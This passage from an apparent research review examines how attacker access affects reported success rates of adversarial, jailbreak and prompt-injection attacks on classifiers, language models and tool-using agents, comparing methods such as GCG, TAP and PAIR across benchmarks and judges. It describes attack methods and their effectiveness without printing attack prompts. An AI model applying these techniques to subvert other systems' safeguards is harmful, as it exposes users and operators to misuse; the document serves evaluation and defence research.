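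Their last case is the 2021 phishing contest. The winners, who worked for the security company Kaspersky, relied on detailed knowledge of how web pages work. They had planned to copy the detectors by querying them many times, but say they gave this up after seeing how few queries the leading team had used. Apruzzese and colleagues doubt parts of this account.

The contest shows that experts can beat a detector without seeing inside it, but not which access real criminals have or prefer. No contestant had the detectors' parameters, and the organisers broke ties by number of queries, which rewarded careful manual work. The detectors also returned a probability for every page, which is much better feedback than the commercial product gave.

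### The search for recorded incidents

Apruzzese and colleagues also looked for real attacks in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures in August 2022. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. In the slides for a February 2023 talk, they reported finding no evidence of a real incident that came from adversarial examples or used gradients.

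"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" reaches a more careful conclusion than its title suggests, and the slides end by returning to the question with "We cannot prove it (yet)." The search could not have settled whether real attackers compute gradients, because its two terms are research jargon that a journalist writing about a fraud is unlikely to use. A report may also describe the damage without explaining how the attacker prepared the input, which may not be known.

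In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) repeat the finding without adding evidence. They cite Apruzzese and colleagues when they write that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade a network intrusion detection system. But Apruzzese and colleagues had examined a general incident database and a phishing detector, not network intrusions. elShehaby and Matrawy trained and attacked about 2,200 configurations of their own models, which doesn't show what real attackers do. Their stronger argument is that outsiders can't normally query a detector inside a company's network, let alone see its gradients.

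Raff and colleagues examined eight cases that others had called real-world attacks. Most came from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and the rest from well-known papers. Several were demonstrations by researchers. In the clearest crime among them, a black-box attack, fraudsters in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past a tax office's facial recognition and obtained $77 million through false invoices.

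Two other cases show how outsiders can get white-box access. One company sold its antivirus software to the public, so anyone could take the product apart and learn how it classified files as safe. Another, a facial recognition provider, exposed its code and training data through a badly configured web service.

Eight cases are too few to show how common each kind of attacker is, and the sample leaves out some of the simplest black-box attackers. Raff and colleagues excluded attacks that people carried out by hand, such as the campaign by Twitter users that got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages. That exclusion makes sense for a study of automated attacks.

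These searches also tend to conflate an attacker's strategy, such as whether they computed gradients, with whether they had access to the model. Someone could download Llama2 and run an attack like RAILS on their own computer for as long as they liked without computing a gradient, so evidence that attackers don't use gradients doesn't show that they lack the model.

### Language models and agents

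None of these studies counts attacks on language models. Grosse and colleagues didn't send their questionnaire to people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. Apruzzese and colleagues finished their paper in December 2022, and the eight cases that Raff and colleagues examined include no jailbreaks or prompt injections. The studies' findings may not carry over to language models, because many of these models are open-weight, so anyone can have white-box access to them.

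Developers' reports on misuse of their own services can provide newer evidence, but they overrepresent black-box attackers. A developer can monitor only the accounts on its own service, and these users normally send prompts and read answers, so nearly everyone it catches will be a black-box attacker. Its logs don't include people who run open-weight models on their own computers. The reports can therefore show what black-box attackers attempt and achieve, but not what share of all attackers they make up.

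A documented prompt injection is even weaker evidence of what access the attacker had. Someone who hides instructions in a web page needs no account with the model's developer, so the attack requires almost no access. The attacker may still have practised on a copy of the same model or through an ordinary subscription. Investigators usually can't tell from the hidden text how the attacker prepared.

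Incident databases include only attacks that someone noticed and reported, the same problem Apruzzese and colleagues ran into. To compare attackers by access, an entry would also have to record what the attacker could see while preparing and what they could see during the attack, since these may differ.

### Whether firms need robust models

Raff and colleagues argue that most firms don't need robust models because white-box attacks are rare. Robust models are usually less accurate on ordinary inputs, and Raff and colleagues estimate that training one can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing.

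Their cost model starts with a simple case. Suppose an ordinary model has accuracy A, a share p of its inputs are attacks, and a robust model would be less accurate by z. Assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that all errors cost the same. Ignoring the cost of training, the robust model is worth having only if

z < A × p

If an ordinary model has 95% accuracy and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model can lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, so it would need at least 94.05%. The limit is lower if attacks are rarer.

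This result depends heavily on the assumption that all errors cost the same. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the costs may differ by orders of magnitude. A bank that wrongly approves a loan to an honest customer may get its money back, while a fraudster may have moved it abroad. If a successful attack costs k times as much as an ordinary error, the same model gives

z < kAp / (1 − p + kp)

With k = 20 and the other numbers unchanged, the robust model could lose about 16 points of accuracy and still be the better choice.

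The other uncertain number is p. Raff and colleagues set it at about zero for all white-box attacks and say their values come from "the scenario and our judgment". They suggest that few white-box attacks have been observed because they are difficult. That may be right, but their paper assumes these attacks are rare and does not measure how often they happen.

They also make exceptions to their advice for governments, banks and companies whose models end up in other firms' products. They expect attacks on models to eventually become the easiest option if firms improve only their ordinary security. From similar evidence, Apruzzese and colleagues draw the more limited conclusion that defences against attackers with partial knowledge deserve research too.

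### Typical attackers and expected harm

A black-box result may be called representative because most attackers have black-box access, or because it predicts how much harm attacks will do. The evidence above supports the first claim, at least for systems that keep their models private. The second claim needs more evidence, because a small group of attackers can do most of the damage.

An invented example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose 1,000 people attack a system, of whom 950 (95%) are black-box attackers who succeed 10% of the time and 50 (5%) are white-box attackers who succeed 90% of the time. Suppose each white-box success also does 20 times as much harm as a black-box success.

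| | Black-box | White-box | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Success rate | 10% | 90% | 14% |
| Successes | 95 | 45 | 140 |
| Harm per success | 1 | 20 | – |
| Total harm | 95 | 900 | 995 |

The average success rate is 14%, so the black-box figure of 10% describes the typical attempt far better than the white-box figure of 90%. But white-box attackers cause 900 of the 995 units of harm, or about 90%. Halving the black-box success rate would prevent less than 5% of the total harm.

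The factor of 20 is arbitrary. White-box attackers would cause half the harm if each of their successes did only about 2.1 times as much damage. If the factor stayed at 20 but they made up 1% of attackers instead of 5%, they would still cause about 65% of the harm.

Raff and colleagues' hospital example suggests an objection. Some white-box attackers get their access by breaking into a company, and an intruder could do a lot of damage without attacking the model. If the intruder would have done 19 of the 20 units of harm anyway, the attack on the model adds only one. White-box attackers then account for 45 of the remaining 140 units, or about a third. The objection is weaker for a model that anyone can download, because attackers don't need to break in.

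None of these studies measures how much harm a successful attack causes at each level of access, so knowing how many attackers are black-box isn't enough to work out how much of the harm they cause.

### Attacks that nobody notices

All the incident evidence comes from attacks that someone noticed, and defenders probably notice some kinds more often than others. A black-box attacker who queries the target leaves a record with each query, and systems like Facebook's look for this pattern. A white-box attacker can prepare the whole attack on a private copy and send a single input to the real system. Someone using a transfer attack can also prepare privately and send one input, so some black-box attackers are also among the hardest to detect.

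In the example above, white-box attackers are responsible for 45 of the 140 successes, or about a third. If defenders notice 38 of the 95 black-box successes but only 2 of the 45 white-box successes, white-box attacks will make up 5% of the 40 attacks in their records. Someone reading those records would reasonably conclude that white-box attacks hardly matter, even though they caused 90% of the harm.

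The phishing study is also too small to rule out a minority like the 1% of attackers who caused most of the harm in the example. Even if the researchers could have recognised every page made with gradients, and had found none among their 100, the true share among similar pages could be as high as 3%, at the 95% confidence level.

Missing evidence doesn't show that white-box attackers are common, either. A phishing page that completely fooled the detector with a crude trick would also be missing from the sample. The argument from cost still gives some reason to think that most undetected attackers are unsophisticated too, but the number of sophisticated ones is unknown.

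Apruzzese and colleagues call for forensic methods that could show how an attacker made an input. For now, they say, the only way to be completely sure is to ask the attacker. Surveys like the one by Grosse and colleagues partly avoid this problem, because a company can report what access it gives outsiders even if it has never noticed an attack.

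## Comparing the black-box and white-box versions of an attack

If a paper reports a 90% success rate for a white-box attack and 20% for a black-box attack, the 70-point gap measures the value of access only if nothing else changed between the two tests. The target model, the attacker's goal, the judge of success, the number of attempts and the computing done on the attacker's own machine all affect the rate, and papers often change several at once.

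The definition of success also varies between papers. *Back in Black* (Mahmood, Rathbun and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 20 black-box attacks on image classifiers and checked which of three conditions each paper had used to define success: the classifier gives a wrong label, the attacker stays within a fixed number of queries, or the altered picture stays within a fixed distance of the original. Only two papers required all three. Nine required a wrong label and a limit on distance, six required only a wrong label, and one required a wrong label within a query limit. The other two fixed the number of queries and reported how much the attack had to alter a typical picture, which isn't a success rate.

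The survey gives the example of two attacks on the same network, Inception v3. The reported success rate is 92.2% for Square and 100% for ZO-ADMM (98% in the survey's table). These numbers don't show which attack is better, because ZO-ADMM's images only had to be misclassified, while Square's also had to stay close to the original.

An attack's success rate can depend as much on the target model as on the attacker's access. Another attack in the survey, PPBA, succeeded on 96.6% of pictures against one standard classifier, ResNet50, and on 67.9% against Inception v3, with the same access and the same limit on altering the pictures.

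### A white-box and a black-box attack on the same agents

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) introduced GCG, the best-known white-box attack on language models. GCG uses a model's gradients to search for an input that gets the model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Zou and colleagues ran it directly on open-weight models, then sent the resulting inputs to commercial chatbots whose parameters they did not have. Many later papers also report both a direct result and a transfer result.

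Like the RAILS study, this pattern changes both the target and the attacker's access. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark of defences against prompt injection, notes a related limit. An earlier study tested four variants of GCG against eight defences, but it can't be extended to proprietary models because the attacks were white-box.

A cleaner comparison runs both kinds of attack on one open-weight model. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) did this in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent carries out a user's task with tools such as email or a bank account, and some of the material it reads contains an attacker's instructions. They combined five user tasks with four attacker goals in each of four domains, for 80 pairs. AgentDojo checks the simulated environment to see whether an attack worked, for example whether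 the agent sent the email, so no language model has to judge the outcome.

The white-box attack adapts GCG. The black-box attack adapts TAP, in which one language model proposes inputs, a second scores the agent's responses, and the search continues from the best-scoring inputs. Each attack has a single-task version, in which the attacker knows exactly what the user will ask, and a universal version, in which the attacker prepares one injection meant to work across many tasks. All the attackers know the agent's system prompt format and its tools, so "black-box" refers only to the model.

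The table gives success rates on two agents. One runs Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, and the other runs GPT-5. The GCG results on GPT-5 come from transfer attacks.

| Attack | Qwen3-4B, single task | Qwen3-4B, universal | GPT-5, single task | GPT-5, universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP with GPT-5 as attacker | 44.6% | 45.2% | 4.5% | 4.7% |
| TAP with GPT-5-mini as attacker | 36.6% | 10.7% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
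| GCG | 23.0% | 24.1% | under 1% | under 1% |

On Qwen3-4B, the black-box attack with the stronger attacker model succeeds almost twice as often as the white-box attack. Both attacks had the same target, tasks, goals and test of success. Hofer and colleagues also gave each attack four independent runs per task and tried each resulting injection six times.

Seeing the parameters isn't a disadvantage, because anyone who has Qwen3-4B can also run TAP on it. So 45.2% is a better estimate than 24.1% of what a white-box attacker could do.

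Several differences in the search help explain the gap. One is that GCG gained little from its gradients. On two of the four domains, Hofer and colleagues compared it with an otherwise identical version that proposed changes at random. The random version succeeded about 33% of the time and the gradient version about 25%. Hofer and colleagues suggest that, on this kind of task, the model's response to small changes is too irregular for the gradient to guide the search well. The random version probably isn't a black-box attack, because it still chooses among its candidates by the probability the model assigns to a particular reply, which an outsider who sees only text can't measure.

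The two attacks also had different search objectives. GCG's was to raise the probability of a fixed reply agreeing to the attacker's request, but an agent can give that reply without carrying out the action. TAP's feedback was closer to the real goal because it included the agent's full response and any tool calls it had made.

More computing might have helped GCG, but by some measures it already had more than TAP. GCG ran 800 steps with 256 candidates each, or up to 204,800 candidates, while TAP's settings allow only about a hundred. A single-task run took about 1.5 hours for GCG and 0.6 hours for TAP, and a universal run took about 21.9 and 2.4 hours. These times leave out an important part of TAP's resources, though, because GPT-5 generated TAP's inputs on OpenAI's computers. GCG had no help from a model of that quality.

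With the smaller GPT-5-mini as the attacker, universal TAP falls from 45.2% to 10.7% on Qwen3-4B, well below GCG's 24.1% (second row of the table). A research group that had used only this model would have found the white-box attack better in the universal setting. *AutoDojo* summarizes its result as black-box search outperforming GCG, which is accurate for the main experiment but leaves out the GPT-5-mini result. GCG also matched or beat TAP in one of the four domains, office work, when both were universal.

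### The transfer version of the white-box attack

Hofer and colleagues then tested the GCG injections prepared on Qwen3-4B against seven other models without further preparation. They used 20 of the 80 pairs and kept only runs in which the injection had worked at least once on Qwen3-4B.

| Target | Single task | Universal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (white-box, the model used in preparation) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
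| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

The first row is the white-box result and the others are transfer results. The 61.3% in the first row comes from runs chosen because they had worked. Over all 80 pairs, the same attack succeeded 23.0% of the time. Choosing successful runs makes sense for testing whether a working attack carries over to another model, as Hofer and colleagues were doing. But it makes the comparison of 61% white-box with under 2% black-box a bad estimate of how much white-box access helps.

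The attacker had the same access to every model below the first row, yet success ranged from 36.0% to under 2%. The size of the drop depends heavily on how closely the target resembles the model used to prepare the attack, so a single "black-box" figure would leave out most of the variation.

The black-box success rate on GPT-5 also depends on which attacker a summary covers. The transfer attacker succeeds less than 1% of the time, while the attacker who can query GPT-5 and uses TAP succeeds 4.7% of the time.

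### Who decides what counts as success

AgentDojo can check whether an email was sent. Jailbreaks are harder to score, because someone has to decide whether a response is harmful and answers the request. Zou and colleagues' paper used a simple test that is still in use, which counts a response as a successful jailbreak if it contains no phrase from a list of refusals.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared this keyword test with a classifier trained on human preferences between responses and with a language model, Qwen3-30B, instructed in writing to check whether the response refuses, how specific it is and how convincing it is. They ran eight jailbreaks on three open-weight models, with the same 50 harmful requests each time, so every percentage below covers 150 cases.

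| Attack | Access needed | Keyword test | Trained classifier | Qwen3 with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | Black-box | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | Black-box | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| GCG | White-box | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| PAP | Black-box | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| No attack | – | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

The attack that uses languages with little training data ranks first among the eight attacks under the keyword test and last under the Qwen3 judge. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final responses from Vicuna, one of the models, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The keyword test counts a translation as a success because it contains no refusal, even though the model hasn't answered the request.

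The choice of judge also reverses the comparison between PAIR, a black-box attack in which a language model revises the input after each response, and GCG, a white-box attack. PAIR leads by 25 points under the keyword test, but GCG leads by 6 under the Qwen3 judge. A paper that ran only these two attacks could therefore report either that white-box access helps or that it doesn't, depending on the judge. The comparison is also uneven because PAIR could draw up to nine responses from the target, of which the judges considered the last three, while GCG had one final response for each request. Nguyen and colleagues don't claim that the differences between attacks are statistically significant.

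The keyword test has an obvious flaw, but the other two judges differ in more than strictness. The classifier scored a jailbreak called DeepInception at zero on all three models, while the Qwen3 judge scored it at 37.3%. Nguyen and colleagues point out that disagreement alone can't show which judge is wrong. Finding out would require independent labels for the individual responses, which they don't have.

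Even a single judge can give very different results depending on what researchers show it. *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey with its own experiments, saved the responses to one jailbreak and scored them twice with the same classifier. Given each response with the attacker's rewritten input, the classifier marked 83% to 94% of them as harmful. Given each response with the original harmful request instead, it marked 3% to 18%. Two papers that name this classifier as their judge may therefore be using different tests.

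The same issue affects attacks that use a judge during the search. In the AgentDojo experiments, the judge that scored TAP's attempts on Qwen3-4B never missed a success, but only 52.3% of the attacks it marked as successful had worked. If Hofer and colleagues had reported the judge's verdicts instead of the results of AgentDojo's checks, the success rate on those attacks would have looked nearly twice as high.

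### The number of attempts

Suppose an attack on a particular request works with probability p each time, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of K attempts works is

1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 0.01, one attempt succeeds 1% of the time, and at least one of 90 attempts succeeds about 60% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues use this example to show that the reported rate can rise this much while the attack stays the same. Real attacks that learn from each response don't fit the formula exactly, but their success rate also rises with more attempts.

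They also had Llama 2 answer each of the 50 harmful requests 100 times with no attack, using the original wording and ordinary sampling settings. In the main experiment, where it answered each request once, it scored 0% under all three judges. After 100 answers it scored 100% under the keyword test and 50% under the Qwen3 judge, although some of the responses were incoherent or off topic. A jailbreak that takes 100 tries therefore has to beat this baseline before its success can be credited to the attack.

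Success rates averaged over attempts can hide differences in how many task pairs an attack succeeds on. Against GPT-5, the single-task and universal versions of TAP had nearly equal average success rates, 4.5% and 4.7%. But over four runs, the universal version succeeded at least once on 30% of the task pairs, and the single-task version on about 14%. The second measure matters more if the concern is an attacker who can keep trying.

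In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) re-ran eleven black-box jailbreaks with the same limit on calls to the target model. An attack succeeds on a request within a budget of B calls if LlamaGuard4, a safety classifier, judges any of the first B responses harmful. With five calls to Llama-3.1-8B, TAP succeeded on 60.5% of requests and BoN, which repeatedly sends random variations of the request, on 43.5%. With 100 calls, BoN succeeded on 96.0% and TAP on 91.5%.

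Which attack did better also depended on the target. At 100 calls to GPT-4o, TAP succeeded on 85.0% of requests and BoN on 54.5%. The best choice of budget depends on the system someone is trying to protect. Grosse and colleagues found that companies mostly allow outsiders either fewer than 100 queries or an unlimited number. For the first group, the relevant results are those at five or ten calls.

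He and colleagues chose calls to the target as the shared unit because every black-box attack makes them, providers limit them, and anyone can count them. Other researchers add up all the computing in an attack, but the computing used by a closed model is not public. Counting only calls to the target also leaves out work done elsewhere. ReNeLLM had the best average result across five models, 98.7% with fewer than four calls to the target per request, but it kept that number low by making many calls to a second language model that rewrote the input. He and colleagues therefore report the two kinds of call separately, and none of the attacks that rely on a second model made few calls of both kinds.

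This way of counting works for ranking black-box attacks but not for comparing them with white-box attacks, since nobody limits the calls of an attacker who holds the model. Giving each attacker a realistic budget instead mixes the effect of access with the effect of a larger budget. That comparison is still more useful for estimating risk than one that gives both attackers the same limit, as long as the paper states both budgets.

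### Baselines with less access than they could use

Suya and colleagues examined ODS-RGF, an attack on image classifiers that queries the target and also uses the attacker's surrogate models. The ODS-RGF paper had shown that the attack needed fewer queries than Square, an established attack that uses no surrogates. But an attacker who has surrogates can use them with Square too.

They built that attacker, which first prepares a transfer attack on the surrogates and sends the result to the target, then runs Square on the images on which this fails. All attackers in the table had access to the same four surrogates, though the original Square does not use them.

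| Attack | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square alone | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Transfer attack, then Square | 100% | 117 |

The simple combination needs less than a tenth as many queries as ODS-RGF and succeeds slightly more often. The original comparison had given the new attack more access than the old one, and the apparent improvement came from that extra access.

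Comparisons across levels of access can go wrong in the same way. In the AgentDojo study, a fair white-box baseline would include TAP as well as GCG. A paper that compares only GCG with TAP compares two methods, and the labels "white-box" and "black-box" describe the access each method needs.

### Time on the attacker's own machine

Papers that compare transfer attacks on images usually let each attack improve its inputs on the surrogate for the same number of steps, often 10 or 40. Suya and colleagues think the number of steps is the wrong thing to hold equal, because a real attacker cares about how long an attack takes and has no reason to stop at step 40.

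Suya and colleagues ran eleven transfer attacks for 100 steps and then for 30 minutes per batch of images. After 100 steps, SMI-FGSM was slightly ahead of MIDI-FGSM. After 30 minutes, MIDI-FGSM was ahead because it is almost twice as fast and could take about twice as many steps. Its success rate rose from below 20% to nearly 80% when it ran long enough. The researchers acknowledge that running time is harder to reproduce than a step count because it depends on the hardware.

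Running an attack for more steps doesn't always help, and the attacker may not know when to stop. Attacks reached almost 100% success on the surrogate almost immediately, while success on the target was still low and rising. Against a classifier trained to resist attack, success on the target peaked after about ten steps, even though the attack's measure of progress on the surrogate kept improving. Researchers can check the target at every step and report the peak, but an attacker who can't query the target has to guess when it occurs, so a peak rate may overstate what that attacker would achieve.

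Attackers of language models often use a second model as a helper, and the choice of helper can change the result as much as running time does. Hong and colleagues ran one jailbreak on Qwen3-8B with four different helpers. Success ranged from 27% to 61% and was highest with Vicuna-13B, an older model with little training to refuse. With GPT-5.2 it was only 42%, partly because that model refused to help on 14% of the requests. In the AgentDojo study, the more capable helper did better. A paper's black-box success rate therefore depends on which helper the researchers had and whether it refused to help, and readers can't learn either from the label "black-box".

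### The same black-box attacks on hosted and open-weight models

Hong and colleagues also ran 16 black-box attacks on two groups of models, with the same 100 harmful requests and the same judge. The first group contains six models that they used only through a provider's service, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4. They call these "black-box models", although anyone can download the parameters of DeepSeek-V3, one of the six. The second group contains five small open-weight models, which they call "white-box models". The attacks used only inputs and outputs in both groups, so the labels describe the models and not the attacker's access.

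The attacks succeeded 26.5% of the time on the hosted models and 36.8% on the open-weight ones. Some of the harmful answers might have been harmful even without an attack, so the gap of about ten points may not show how much easier open-weight models are to jailbreak. Hong and colleagues therefore also sent each request without any attack and compared the two answers.

| | Hosted models | Open-weight models |
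|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers with no attack | 10.3% | 36.0% |
| Newly harmful because of the attack | +20.4% | +21.2% |
| No longer harmful because of the attack | −4.2% | −20.3% |
| Harmful answers under attack | 26.5% | 36.8% |

Each column adds up, apart from rounding. The attacks turned safe answers into harmful ones about equally often in the two groups, with a difference of 0.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.8 to 1.3). The whole gap in success rates comes from the first and third rows. The open-weight models answered many more harmful requests without being attacked, and attacks more often spoiled those answers.

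An attack can make a model give fewer harmful answers. Ministral-8B, one of the open-weight models, gave harmful answers to 55.2% of the plain requests but only 24.8% on average under attack. Hong and colleagues found cases in which a model answered the plain request but failed to understand the rewritten one. A small model can score well because it is too weak to follow the attack, which doesn't show that it is safe. Hofer and colleagues suspected something similar of Gemma3-4B, which resisted their injections better than Qwen3-4B but was also worse at ordinary tasks.

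Hong and colleagues don't attribute the remaining difference between the groups to access, because hosted models also differ in size, safety training and the provider's own filters. Results within the hosted group range from 4.7% for GPT-5.2 to 49.2% for DeepSeek-V3, a wider spread than the gap between the groups. The average for such a group depends mostly on which models the researchers included.

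Their data also allow a comparison of black-box and white-box attacks on the same targets, because on the open-weight models they ran four additional attacks, which need access to the models' internals.

| Model | Average of 16 black-box attacks | Average of 4 white-box attacks | Best black-box attack | Best white-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 24.8% | 48.3% | 71.0% | 81.1% |
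| Yi-1.5-6B | 46.4% | 47.0% | 85.0% | 96.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.4% | 55.0% | 90.0% | 98.0% |
| Phi-4 | 29.5% | 30.4% | 80.0% | 81.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.0% | 30.7% | 97.0% | 78.0% |

The averages are a poor measure of what an attacker could achieve, because an attacker can choose a stronger method. The averages would also rise if the researchers dropped the weakest methods. The last two columns are a better measure. They show white-box attacks leading on four models, by between 1 and 11 points. On Qwen3-8B the best black-box attack leads by 19 points. A white-box attacker can use that attack too, and so could succeed on at least 97% of these requests, rather than the 78% reached by the best white-box attack.

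## How surveys and benchmarks choose which attacker's figure to report

Few papers test black-box and white-box attacks on the same target with the same judge, so someone summarising dozens of papers has to work with whatever conditions the researchers chose. They usually have room for only one number per paper. They can follow the weakest-attacker rule, quote the result for the attacker with the most access, or quote the paper's highest success rate regardless of the attacker. They can also list every setting separately instead of choosing one number.

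### Four invented papers

Suppose four papers attack the same model with the same goal and judge, and two of them test only one kind of attacker.

| Paper | Black-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 90% |
| B | 45% | not tested |
| C | 20% | 95% |
| D | not tested | 80% |

The next table ranks the papers under each rule. The first two rules each have a strict version, which uses one access level for every paper, and a loose version, which uses whatever each paper reports.

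| Rule | Ranking | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest attacker, strict (black-box only) | B 45%, A 30%, C 20% | 31.7% |
| Weakest attacker each paper reports | D 80%, B 45%, A 30%, C 20% | 43.8% |
| Strongest attacker, strict (white-box only) | C 95%, A 90%, D 80% | 88.3% |
| Strongest attacker each paper reports | C 95%, A 90%, D 80%, B 45% | 77.5% |
| Highest success rate | C 95%, A 90%, D 80%, B 45% | 77.5% |

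Papers A, B and C rank in the order B, A, C under the weakest-attacker rule and C, A, B under the loose strongest-attacker rule. A survey could therefore call C's attack the most or the least effective of the three, depending on the rule it used, and still quote every paper accurately.

Using "the weakest attacker each paper reports" causes a worse problem with Paper D, because it compares D's white-box 80% with B's black-box 45%. D comes first only because its researchers skipped the black-box test. If they had run one and got 25%, D would have dropped to third. This loose rule therefore favors papers that leave out the harder test.

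The strict version avoids this by leaving D blank in the black-box column. B's blank in the white-box column can be filled in as "at least 45%", because a white-box attacker could run B's black-box attack. D's paper gives no lower or upper bound on what a black-box attacker could do.

Reporting the strongest attacker's figure and reporting the highest success rate give the same ranking here because white-box attacks did better than black-box attacks in the two papers that tested both. The two methods would give different figures for the prompt-injection study by Hofer and colleagues, where the black-box attack did better on Qwen3-4B, so reporting the attacker labelled strongest would give the lower number.

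Quoting the highest rate also favours papers that test many settings. Suppose an attack has a 50% chance of success on each of ten models, and researchers try it with 50 requests per model. The ten measured success rates will vary by chance, and the highest will be about 61% on average. A paper that tested one model would report about 50% for the same attack.

### What benchmarks do

RobustBench comes closest to the strongest-attacker rule, since it ranks image classifiers by their results against AutoAttack, which needs white-box access. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the norm in earlier robustness research, when most tests were white-box and most models were open. It adds that the public leaderboards of that time excluded defences that were hard to evaluate, such as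 those relying on randomness or on steps without a usable gradient. That made the rankings more reliable, but it would also have excluded a commercial service with a hidden filter.

Benchmarks for language models have to cover such services, and they mostly list threat models separately. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) accepts any attack on a fixed set of 100 harmful requests, whatever access it needs, and compares them all with the same metrics. Each row of its leaderboard is one attack on one model with one defence, with columns for the threat model, the average number of queries and the success rate. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reproduces several rows for Llama-2-7B protected by a filter that rejects odd-looking text.

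| Attack | Threat model | Average queries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | White-box | 12.8 million | 1% |
| PAIR | Black-box | 2,205 | 0% |
| AIM | Black-box | – | 0% |

The leaderboard also has a separate label for attackers who see log-probabilities, so it doesn't force every attack into one of two categories. Readers can compare attacks with the same label, or sort by success rate, which brings back the highest-rate rule.

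A note beside GCG gives 256,000 queries, a fiftieth of the average in the next column, and there is no explanation for the difference. The low rates are also weak evidence that the filter works. Chao and colleagues warn that attacks prepared on an undefended model give only a lower bound on what a worst-case attacker could do, and they ask for attacks designed for the particular defence.

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) compares 18 attack methods on 33 models and defended systems. It defines the attack success rate for one method, one target and one harmful behaviour. The attacker's access affects this rate only through what each method requires. The paper reports a grid of results with no single overall figure, and concludes that no attack or defence is effective everywhere.

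They built a benchmark mainly because success rates from separate papers could not be compared. Ten earlier papers had used nine different evaluation setups. One overlooked setting, how long a response researchers let the model write before scoring it, could change the success rate by up to 30%. C's black-box result differs from 50% by that much, so a setting the papers didn't mention could change any of the rankings above.

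The prompt-security survey by Hong and colleagues goes furthest in reporting results separately. They tie each result to a particular combination of model, attack, defence, set of requests and judge, and call two results directly comparable only if all of these and their settings match. They run an attack only where the access it needs is available, which gives 612 combinations for the hosted models and 1,050 for the open-weight ones, counting every defence setting.

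A list of 1,662 success rates is too many for a reader to take in, so Hong and colleagues also publish averages and an interactive leaderboard. By listing every rate, they avoid choosing the wrong one to report, but anyone who quotes the survey still has to choose.

None of these benchmarks builds its tables with the weakest-attacker rule. They either fix the access level in advance or keep the results apart.

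### What a count of papers can show

Narrative surveys have a different problem because they don't rerun the attacks. Shahriar and colleagues read 86 papers on threats to agents and recorded the attacker access that each assumed. Of the 77 that stated it, 40 (51.9%) assumed a black-box attacker who can query the system, and 21 (27.3%) assumed an attacker with no access to the model, such as one who plants text on a web page that the agent will read. Another 12 (15.6%) assumed white-box access, and 4 (5.2%) assumed grey-box access.

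The shares add up to 100%, so each paper counts once, even if it tested two kinds of attacker. The figures come without a rule for choosing the category of such a paper. If the survey classified these papers by their weakest attacker, the white-box share would understate how often researchers test white-box attacks.

The labels are also a poor guide to what an attacker needs to prepare an attack. Shahriar and colleagues report that 20.9% of the papers require training or gradient access. That matches 18 of the 86, which is more than the 16 white-box and grey-box papers combined. Some of the extra papers may be among the nine that didn't state the attacker's access, and others may use gradients on a surrogate model but count as black-box.

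These figures count research papers, so they don't show that about four in five attackers on agents are outsiders. Shahriar and colleagues warn that the distribution partly reflects "what is convenient to study". A black-box test needs no model weights, training pipeline or special instruments. They suspect that convenience also affects which attack channels papers study. Of the papers that describe a channel, 56.8% use ordinary conversation, which researchers can test without giving the agent tools or a memory.

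The argument for reporting black-box results under the weakest-attacker rule is circular if it treats the number of papers that assume black-box attackers as a sign of what attackers do. The questionnaire by Grosse and colleagues, which asked companies what outsiders could access, is better evidence, though it didn't cover agents.

A paper's subject often also determines what access the attacker is assumed to have. Attacks that plant a hidden trigger during training assume access to training, and attacks on messages between agents assume access to those messages. Shahriar and colleagues conclude that the assumed access depends on which part of the system is attacked and has little to do with the attacker's resources. Comparing white-box with black-box papers in this survey therefore partly means comparing different kinds of attack.

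They also take the many successful black-box attacks as evidence that outsiders can compromise agents without special privileges. The attacks do show that this is possible, though a few solid demonstrations would be enough. The number of published successes doesn't show how often outsiders succeed, because researchers are less likely to publish an attack that failed.

For individual attacks, the survey mostly quotes the rates that the papers themselves highlight. One attack that needs no access to the model reaches "up to" 96.7%, and another that tampers with a model's training reaches "up to" 100%. A reader could easily rank the second above the first, although its attacker needs far more access. A reader could also be misled by two papers that report the same average success rate of 84.30%, because one averages across 13 underlying models, the other averages across three application domains,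 and they count different events as success.

Shahriar and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. They found 124 benchmarks and data sets in the papers, 93 of which were used in only one paper. They conclude that nobody can rank two jailbreaks or two defences from the published figures without running both again.

### The case for testing as an outsider

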